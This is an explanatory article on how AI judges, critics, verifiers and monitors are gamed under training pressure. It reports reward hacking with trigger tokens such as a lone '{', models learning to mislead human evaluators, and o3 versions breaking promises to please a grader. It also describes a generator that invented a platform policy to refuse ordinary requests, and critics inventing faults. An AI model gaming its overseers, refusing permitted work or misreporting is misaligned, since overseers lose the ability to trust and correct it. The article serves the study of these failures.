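# Optimization pressure on AI overseers: how critics, monitors and judges are gamed

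## Critics, monitors and judges, and how training puts pressure on them

An AI overseer is a system whose verdict on another model's output helps to train, select, correct or stop that model. People do this work too, but they are slow and expensive. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one human judgement costs a dollar or more, while one from a leading language model costs less than a cent. Developers have therefore handed much of the checking to other models. The model being checked is called the generator, or the policy in papers on reinforcement learning.

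Training a generator to get good verdicts from an overseer can improve the verdicts without improving the work, so an overseer that was accurate before training may be unreliable afterward.

### How a score changes a model

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, picking each at random according to a list of probabilities, so the same question can produce many different answers. Reinforcement learning uses that variety. The training program samples several answers to a question, an overseer scores them, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It repeats this for thousands of questions.

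Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares each answer with the others in its group. An answer with score $r_i$ gets the "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the generator writes eight answers to an arithmetic problem, and the overseer gives two of them a 1 and the rest a 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two accepted answers each get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, by an amount that depends on the size of the advantage. If all eight answers had the same score, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

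This formula has no term for whether an answer is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. The usual restraint is a "KL penalty", named after KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a frozen copy made before training. The penalty limits how far the generator can drift to raise its score, but it doesn't correct the score.

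The score can come from several sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a model to predict those preferences and score new answers. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people with a language model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) checks something definite, such as whether a final number is correct or a program passes its tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that all of these methods share a weakness, because they train a model to score well on a simpler stand-in for what the developers want.

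Best-of-n selection does something similar without training. The generator writes n answers, a model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If developers then fine-tune the generator on the selected answers, the method becomes rejection sampling. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) cites a result by Yang and colleagues that best-of-n asymptotically optimizes the same objective as reinforcement learning, reward minus a KL penalty.

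Best-of-n sampling can also select for flaws in the scoring model. A statistical treatment with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), warns that a larger n may make it easier to find outputs that exploit the scoring model's errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that one output in a thousand is worthless but exploits a flaw that earns it the top score. A user who draws a single answer gets such an output 0.1% of the time. With n = 100, the chance that the batch contains at least one, and that one therefore wins, is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Best-of-n can only pick from what the generator already writes, whereas reinforcement learning would raise the one-in-a-thousand rate itself. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n does.

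### Judge, critic, verifier, monitor

A judge gives a score or a preference. For example, someone might ask a language model which of two draft replies to an angry customer is better. A reward model is a judge trained to output a number. Other judges are ordinary language models given instructions, sometimes with a rubric, which is a list of things a good answer must contain. One early judge prompt, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, includes an instruction not to be influenced by the order or length of the answers, which suggests its designers worried that these would bias the judge.

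A critic describes in words what is wrong with a piece of work, for example that a loop in a spreadsheet macro skips the last row. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF at OpenAI to train critics that write such comments on code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critique to a human's in 63% of cases, but the critics also reported bugs that did not exist.

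A verifier decides whether an answer or a proof is correct. Many verifiers are programs that compare a final answer with a reference, run code against a set of tests, or, like the proof checker Lean, check every step of a formal proof. Other verifiers are language models, which developers often use when no rule can make the comparison.

A monitor watches for misbehaviour and flags it. For example, if an AI agent has permission to tidy up someone's files, a monitor reads each command as the agent issues it and raises an alert if the agent starts deleting backups.

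These names describe jobs, not kinds of machine. The same language model can judge answers during training and monitor an agent afterwards.

### Two kinds of error

An overseer can err by passing something bad (a false acceptance) or by rejecting or flagging something good (a false alarm). Many papers instead write "false positive", which usually means a false acceptance when the overseer is a verifier but a false alarm when it is a monitor.

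The more common type of error depends on the overseer. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Rule-based checkers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. For example, a checker that matches strings of characters may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". Both kinds of checker have exceptions to this pattern, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that what a checker checks and who built it matter more than its type.

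Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Given 100 answers, of which 40 are right, it passes 36 of the 40 right answers and 12 of the 60 wrong ones. Three quarters of the 48 answers it passes are correct, which is good enough for many purposes.

Suppose training then teaches the generator to end every wrong answer with a confident line of checking, and the judge, whose weights haven't changed, now accepts 70% of the wrong answers. The generator still gets 40 answers right. The judge passes 36 of those and 42 wrong ones, so the total passed rises from 48 to 78. Without the added line, the generator would have needed about 83 right answers to reach 78 passes.

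| | Right answers | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| After real improvement | 83 | 75 | 3 | 78 |
| After wrong answers became more acceptable | 40 | 36 | 42 | 78 |

The bottom two rows look the same in the last column. Telling them apart takes a hidden check, which is a better measure of quality that the developers keep out of training and use only for auditing. The bottom row is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

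The false acceptances also weaken the training signal. At the start, a right answer earned the reward 90% of the time and a wrong one 20%, a gap of 70 percentage points. Afterwards the gap is 20 points. Gupta and Joshi write this gap as $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the false-acceptance rate and $\rho^-$ the false-alarm rate. When the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, J scales the training signal. If the judge came to accept 95% of wrong answers, J would be −0.05, and training would push the generator away from right answers.

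### Goodhart's law, and mistakes that something is searching for

The general principle, in its familiar wording, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea from Goodhart through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it.

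Optimizing a measure can fail to serve the intended goal in at least four ways, which *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, takes from Manheim and Garrabrant. The essay illustrates the mildest, regressional Goodhart, with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidates are on average less able than their height suggests. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization goes beyond the range in which the measure tracked the goal. For causal Goodhart, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no more informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the generator actively manipulates the measure. The 2022 paper did not study this case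 because its models were too weak to do this, and it warned that its results might not hold for models that were strong enough.

A generator can learn to exploit an overseer's mistakes without a plan or any notion of being judged. When sampling produces an answer that the overseer wrongly accepts, the update makes similar answers more likely, so the next batch contains more of them. The mistake has to be repeatable, because random errors give training no pattern to learn. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if, given whether the answer is correct, it is unrelated to the question and to the content of the answer. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the question or answer, such as a keyword.

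Verifier errors can differ greatly in the damage they do. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated less and collapsed at 30%. Egashira and colleagues instead altered an otherwise perfect arithmetic verifier to pass any answer containing a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", the model put it before mostly sound working. Soon almost every answer earned the reward, which left little to learn from, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the keyword was "python", the model began writing Python-like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean training. The verifier's initial error rate did not reliably predict collapse, which could happen even when that rate was very low.

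These were planted errors on a simple task, but ordinary overseers also make repeatable errors. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a language-model verifier that told right from wrong with an accuracy of 0.979 on the answers a generator normally writes. The same verifier accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 63% of problems. This error barely affected the accuracy figure because a generator hardly ever writes a lone "{" until it is rewarded for doing so. Training searches among all the mistakes an overseer could make, including those that a test on ordinary answers doesn't reveal.

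A generator cannot always exploit a repeatable mistake. In the coding benchmark MBPP, the tests for particular tasks accept some wrong programs, though nobody planted these errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that these leaky tests inflated the training reward but left accuracy on unseen problems unchanged, and that the false acceptances did not grow over 800 training steps. Exploitation seems to depend on whether the generator can find a trigger and reproduce it.

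This gives some reason to think that AI overseers need more care under optimization pressure than their accuracy suggests. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise (close to random error) but low bias (repeatable error), while labels from AI models have little noise and a lot of bias.

### Where the pressure comes from

Optimization pressure is repeated updating or selection that favours whatever scores higher on a given signal. An overseer can come under this pressure in four ways, which differ in what is changing and whose score is being optimized.

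In the simplest case, which includes all the examples so far, training optimizes a generator against an overseer whose weights are fixed. The overseer's error rates still change, because training changes the answers it evaluates.

Optimization pressure can also act on the overseer directly, when it is trained on a reward of its own. McAleese and colleagues trained their critics this way. Any such reward is another proxy for good oversight. If graders prefer critiques that list more problems and cannot check every item, an invented bug can raise the critic's reward as much as a real one. Raising reward in this way is called overseer reward hacking, and it can happen even if the generator doesn't change.

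Some developers train the generator and overseer together, so that each adapts to the other. They hope the overseer will learn to close each loophole as the generator finds it. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the pair often ends up exploiting the loopholes instead, but they don't present this as an experimental finding. At worst, the two collude, behaving in ways that earn both of them reward but defeat the purpose of the check.

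Finally, developers choose overseers by their scores, which puts pressure on them even without training. If a developer tests twenty judges on 100 items, and each judge has a true accuracy of 80% and makes its errors independently, chance will move a score by about four points either way. The best of the twenty will therefore typically score around 87%, but its true accuracy is still 80%, the same as the others. A developer who expects 87% from it in use has overestimated it because of regressional Goodhart.

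A single project can have all of these problems, and a check that exposes one may miss another. On a fresh set of ordinary test answers, the lucky judge would score about 80% again. But those answers would not reveal that a judge accepts a lone "{", because ordinary answers don't contain one. To find that flaw, the developers have to look at what the generator writes after training.

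## How a model learns to exploit a judge that does not change

Even a judge whose weights never change can lose track of quality as the generator it scores changes.

### Quality rises, then falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality through a training run takes a huge number of human judgements, so they instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used its choices to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a generator against a proxy and tracked the gold score of the generator's answers as optimization progressed.

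Both scores rose at first. Then the gold score peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold curves well, one for best-of-n selection and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

Here R is the gold score, set so that the starting model averages zero. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting one. The coefficient α reflects how much real improvement each unit of distance produces early on, and β reflects how quickly further distance reduces that improvement. Both coefficients depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on.

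By calculus, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Once the gold score falls below zero, the optimized model is worse than the starting model, although its proxy score is far higher.

Best-of-n approaches its peak slowly because its KL divergence is only log n − (n−1)/n, which is 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000 and found that it still fit.

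Plain noise in the proxy can't explain these curves. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and both average zero. Then an answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ has an expected true score of

$$\hat{x}\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

where X is the true score and Z the noise. If the two variances are equal, half of every point gained on the proxy is real. This is regressional Goodhart, and it makes gains disappointing, but the true score still never goes down. Since the measured gold scores did go down, the proxies must have had errors of some other kind.

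The same pattern appears with current language-model judges. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o mini marking each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much, grade answers to a separate set of questions. On those questions, the model's score from the training judge climbed to 72%, while its score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

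One judge may simply be stricter than the other, so the gap between them is not itself evidence of hacking. But a constant difference in strictness would shift a whole curve up or down, not make one curve fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues concede that this test cannot rule out an important possibility, that the gold judge's own errors change as the generator changes.

### Which flaw gets found

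A judge may have dozens of flaws, and a falling gold score doesn't show which of them the generator is exploiting, though sometimes it is obvious. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one flaw when a training run collapsed. The generator's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with no solution after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was marking these as correct. Some well-known models sometimes accepted even a single colon as a correct answer.

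It would be more useful to know in advance. Lyu and colleagues, who found the judge that accepts a lone "{", set out to predict which flaw a generator would exploit first. Their idea is that training can only reinforce a pattern that the generator writes and the judge accepts, so both rates should matter. They call the product exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

where N is the number of answers per training step (256 in their experiments), p is the share of answers in which the generator produces the pattern, and a is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is thus the number of undeserved rewards the pattern can expect per step at the start of training.

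Suppose 2% of a generator's answers do no mathematics and end with a boast that an advanced algorithm has confirmed the result, and the judge accepts these 60% of the time. Another 0.5% merely assert that the answer follows from known theorems, and the judge accepts those 90% of the time. In 256 answers, the boast would be rewarded about 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 3.1 times and the assertion about 256 × 0.005 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2 times. Because the boast is rewarded more than twice as often, it should become common first. Someone auditing the judge alone would worry more about the assertion, because the judge accepts it at a higher rate.

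To test this, Lyu and colleagues collected 14 kinds of worthless answer and measured how often each judge accepted them on 471 mathematics problems. Their generator, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, rarely wrote such answers on its own; they found only 19 in 174,760 responses. So before the main training, they fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless ones. They did this for three starting models, varying the mix so that each kind of worthless answer made up 0.3% of the examples for one model, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This design separates how often the generator writes each kind from how readily a judge accepts it.

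They then ran 36 main training runs of 300 steps each, using seven judges. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The pattern the judge accepted most readily was exploited first in only six of those runs, and the pattern the generator produced most often in two.

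They also tested how well each measure separates exploited patterns from unexploited ones, using AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the 24 runs with their four core judges, exposure scored 0.974, the acceptance rate alone 0.937 and the production rate alone 0.847. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers scored 0.379, which is worse than guessing. The comparison is a little unfair to accuracy, since a single figure per judge can't rank that judge's flaws against each other. But even between judges, higher accuracy went with more exploitation. A verifier with an accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with an accuracy of 0.933, was exploited in one of three.

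Exposure also predicted the time to exploitation. In the main runs, no pattern that started with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step spread within 300 steps. Above that level, doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to exploitation, as expected if a pattern needs a fairly fixed number of rewards (a few hundred here) before it spreads.

The planted habits are the main weakness of this evidence. They made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, which is far from natural. In a follow-up, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns at a time, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of the simpler measures, and exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs. But the generator was still small, the problems all had whole-number answers, and the detectors only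 recognised the 14 known patterns. A larger model might exploit a flaw that nobody has thought of, and nobody could compute that flaw's exposure beforehand.

### Why exploitation needs hard problems

Every case of exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it solved five to seven times in eight, there were none. The reason lies in how GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, an accepted answer receives the advantage

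$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

(The 7/8 comes from using the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven rather than eight.) Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted around 20% of answers on hard problems, so an accepted answer had an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted around 64%, and the advantage was about 0.7. Accepted fakes therefore got a larger advantage on hard problems, because most honest attempts failed there.

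Rejected answers have negative advantages, so a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the rest of the group. Applied to the two invented patterns above, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Pattern | Produced | Accepted | Undeserved rewards per step | Average advantage, hard problems | Average advantage, easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boast | 2% | 60% | 3.1 | +0.94 | −0.08 |
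| Bare assertion | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 | +1.64 | +0.51 |

On easy problems, training would slowly discourage the boast, because honest work passes more often. It would still reinforce the assertion, but the assertion is rare and the effect is small. On hard problems, training would reinforce both patterns, and the boast more in total because the generator writes it four times as often as the assertion.

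The assertion may overtake the boast later. Once boasts fill most of a group, the average acceptance rate approaches 60%, so a boast no longer scores above average, but an assertion accepted 90% of the time still does. Lyu and colleagues saw this in three of four runs with similar pairs, where the pattern accepted more often had replaced the first by step 300. In the fourth run, the generator had stopped writing the more accepted pattern by then, so training could not reinforce it.

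This is awkward for developers, since a model has the most to learn from hard problems. It also suggests that a judge could look safe in a pilot run on easy problems and then fail in the real training run. The two sets of problems also differed somewhat in source, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference in results.

### Flaws that come along with good work

A pattern's starting rate doesn't stay fixed for long, because training for real quality can also raise it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a testbed called CHERRL to study this. The researchers rewarded a generator, Qwen3-4B, with an ordinary rubric judge's score plus a bonus whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as particular words, a set format, phrases of blessing or open self-praise. Because they tracked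 the score and the bonus separately, they could see when the generator began optimizing for the bonus.

The model learned to exploit the judge in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the feature the judge favoured was associated with successful answers early in training. On an instruction-following dataset, for example, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and its exploitation began at step 478. A plausible explanation is that training first reinforces a harmless-looking habit because it accompanies good work, and the judge's bias then becomes the main reason the habit grows, but six cases are too few to confirm this.

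No hacking appeared in the other two settings, which rewarded blessings on the instruction-following data and a set format on medical questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the generator wrote these too rarely to discover the bonus, which fits the exposure account. Even after the generator discovered the format bonus on the instruction-following data, it was slow to exploit it, and it managed to write in that format only 66% of the time when asked directly.

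Training with the ordinary judge raised the generator's score on the medical benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus instead lowered it to 36.1, below the untrained generator's score.

Self-praise also arises outside laboratory experiments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained a model to predict what a computer system would return after a command, with a language model scoring the predictions against a rubric. The trained model began adding self-praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". In response, the team mixed in a smaller reward from programs that check the output exactly, told the judge which parts of a prediction should match word for word, and removed everything except the prediction before the judge read it.

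### When the better judge is fooled too

All of this assumes that somebody can see the true quality. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how that assumption can fail. They repeated the gold-and-proxy design with modern models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. For the proxies, they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the gold judge's scores from 0 to 9. Some proxies gave a score immediately, while others, the reasoning judges, first wrote out reasoning that they had learned by imitating the gold judge's.

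Every generator trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually got a score of nearly 9 from that judge, while its score from the gold judge peaked and then collapsed. Larger training judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but even the largest didn't prevent it. Giving the largest judge detailed rubrics written by the gold judge didn't prevent it either.

The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters only seemed to solve the problem. The gold judge's scores for generators trained against them rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that a generator built on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests. Asked for an essay on good habits, it replied that platform policy forbade essays, added text imitating the end of its answer, and then wrote a favourable review of its own refusal. It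 had made up the policy to fit the request. All of the more than 100 examples they inspected used this strategy. The gold judge gave such answers top marks, although its instructions were to look for answers crafted to win a high score and to treat them as very poor.

The trick also worked on another judge and another kind of test. This small model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. Generators built on the two other starting models did not do as well there.

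A judge's ability to reason was not enough to produce this result. Judges that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, without imitating the gold judge's thinking, led to the usual collapse in gold scores. Judges trained to think only briefly did too, as did the smallest reasoning judge, though the drop was smaller. On ordinary answers, the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally well with imitation (85.9, where 100 is perfect) and without it (85.1). Yet training against this judge led to high gold scores only for the version with imitation. One possible explanation is that a judge taught to think like the gold judge also picks up its blind spots, so whatever fools it also fools the gold judge. If so, the high gold scores come from the generator exploiting a flaw that both judges share, and don't show that the judge is safer.

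Models can learn to exploit human judges in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained older models against stand-ins for human approval, then asked people to judge the results. For questions about long passages, the stand-ins were reward models trained on human judgements. For programming problems, the stand-in was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

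Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their answers more often. Evaluators with three minutes per question accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. After training, they were wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two options, which is worse than random guessing. With a different reward model, trained on general chat preferences, the acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. On programming, it rose by 18.3 percentage points, even though evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code.

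Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, and no person scored answers during training. The models learned to invent supporting evidence and to write tangled programs that passed simple tests because the automated stand-ins for human judges rewarded both. The human evaluators had similar weaknesses. They had limited time, so the figures are weak evidence of what a careful expert would miss. But developers can afford to collect only quick judgements in bulk.

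### Models that aim at the grader

So far, exploitation has looked like a set of habits that a model picks up one at a time during training. A model might instead learn a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is hard to observe because a model trying to satisfy the grader and one trying to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards doing the task.

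They solved this by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented memos, articles and papers in which the automated grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. The model could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

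They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

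Højmark and colleagues also ran the experiment with harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later versions of the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed much less change, which makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests but mixed on the other two, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

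Exposure, the rate at which a model currently writes some pattern, may be a poor guide to its later behavior if the model reasons about its grader, because it could start using the pattern as soon as it came to believe that the grader rewards it. The results from Lyu and colleagues' small generator are not evidence either way. Reward-seeking also makes the problem more like adversarial Goodhart.

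### Stronger judges, early stopping and drift penalties

Developers might limit this with ordinary precautions, such as using a better judge, stopping training before quality falls, and penalising the generator for straying too far from its starting point. There is some evidence for each of these, though the least for the penalty.

In the 2022 experiments, the drift penalty made the generator stop moving sooner but did not improve its gold score at any given distance from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their training settings. But Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their largest non-reasoning judge and got similar reward hacking every time. This makes sense, because a generator that can drift only a limited distance can still drift toward a trick as easily as toward better work. Lyu and colleagues used no such penalty, so we can't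 tell from their runs whether one would have stopped the rarer patterns from spreading.

Some improvements to a judge do help. In the 2022 experiments, larger proxies and proxies trained on more data led to higher gold scores. But size and ordinary accuracy don't reliably predict how well a judge resists tricks. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted the bare words "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67.0% of the time on one set of questions, while the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family did so 11.7% of the time. Of the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested, one of the hardest to fool had only half a billion parameters. A 2026 model with 35 billion parameters accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of problems.

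Known flaws are fairly easy to repair, but the repair may not protect a judge against other kinds of flaws. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The new judge almost never accepted any of the ten empty answers they tested, none of which had been in the added data. But when Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern in two of their runs, the generator exploited a different one, only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

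Of the possible remedies, early stopping has the strongest case. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues tried to make the rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of its criteria at each step. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric, 18.0 points with 30% of the criteria ignored, and 16.4 points with 50% ignored. On medical questions, the peak scores were between 30.9% and 31.5% with or without the change, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would have lost little by using the full rubric.

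Knowing when to stop training requires a hidden check that the generator isn't also fooling. In the experiment with reasoning judges, the gold score was rising fastest just as the generator was perfecting its fake refusals, so a developer watching that score would have kept training. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that hurried human evaluators might not have stopped either. Liu and colleagues discovered the fake refusals by reading the answers.

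## How a critic games the reward it is trained on

The experiments so far trained only the generator. Overseer reward hacking becomes possible when developers also train the overseer, because it can learn to raise its own reward without getting better at overseeing.

Suppose a critic reviews a program that crashes on an empty file. The critic reports that the program is faulty but gives as its reason a memory leak that doesn't exist. If its reward depends only on the verdict, it gets the same reward as a critic that found the crash. Two other failures can look like this kind of gaming. The critic may make an honest error and miss the crash, but this lowers its reward, so further training should make the error rarer. Or the generator may have learned to add a comment saying that another function handles empty files, and the critic passes the code because of it. In that case the generator has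 fooled the critic, which raises the generator's reward rather than the critic's.

A single invented leak may be an ordinary error. Inventing leaks becomes reward hacking when training makes it more common because it earns reward, even if the critic doesn't intend it. To test for this, developers could freeze the generator, keep training the critic, and periodically have experts check a sample of its critiques. If the reward rises but the experts find the critiques no better, the critic is hacking its reward.

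A critic can usually game its reward because the reward doesn't measure everything that matters. A program can easily check whether a verdict matches a label, or whether the generator's next attempt succeeds. It is much harder to check whether the critic's stated reasons are true, so many rewards leave that out. False reasons do harm because people and generators act on them. If a critic wrongly blames a crash on a memory leak, a programmer may spend an afternoon looking for the leak without fixing the crash.

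### Right scores, invented faults

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran into this problem when it trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so the company needed a verifier that could read it. To build one, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*) gathered 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0.

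The verifier reads a proof, lists the faults it finds, and gives a score s′. If the mathematicians' score was s, the verifier's reward is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

multiplied by a format term, which is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't.

This formula does not include the faults the verifier lists. If a proof deserves 0, a verifier that gives it 0 receives the full reward whether the fault it names is real or invented. A verifier that finds the real flaw but mistakes it for a minor one gives 0.5 and receives only 0.5, less than one that invents a flaw and gives 0. A verifier that answers 0.5 every time never receives less than 0.5, and if the three scores were equally common, it would average 0.67 without reading any proofs.

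Shao and colleagues' remedy was a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the verifier's faults exist and whether they justify its score. Mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those ratings. Its score then became another factor in the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

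The table shows the effect on a proof that deserves 0, with made-up ratings from the meta-verifier.

| The verifier's analysis | Score reward | Meta-verifier's rating | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the fatal flaw, gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a flaw, gives 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names the flaw but calls it minor, gives 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Because the reward multiplies its terms, the verifier can no longer make up for worthless reasons with a correct score. On proofs held out from training, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed just as accurate.

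The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the meta-verifier did the grading. Training had rewarded the verifier for high ratings from the meta-verifier, so those ratings should have gone up whether the analyses became more truthful or only more convincing to the meta-verifier. A hidden check would have used mathematicians, or at least a different model, as graders. The starting figure of 0.85 also suggests that most analyses were already sound, so the case is better evidence that a loophole existed than that the verifier had come to rely on it.

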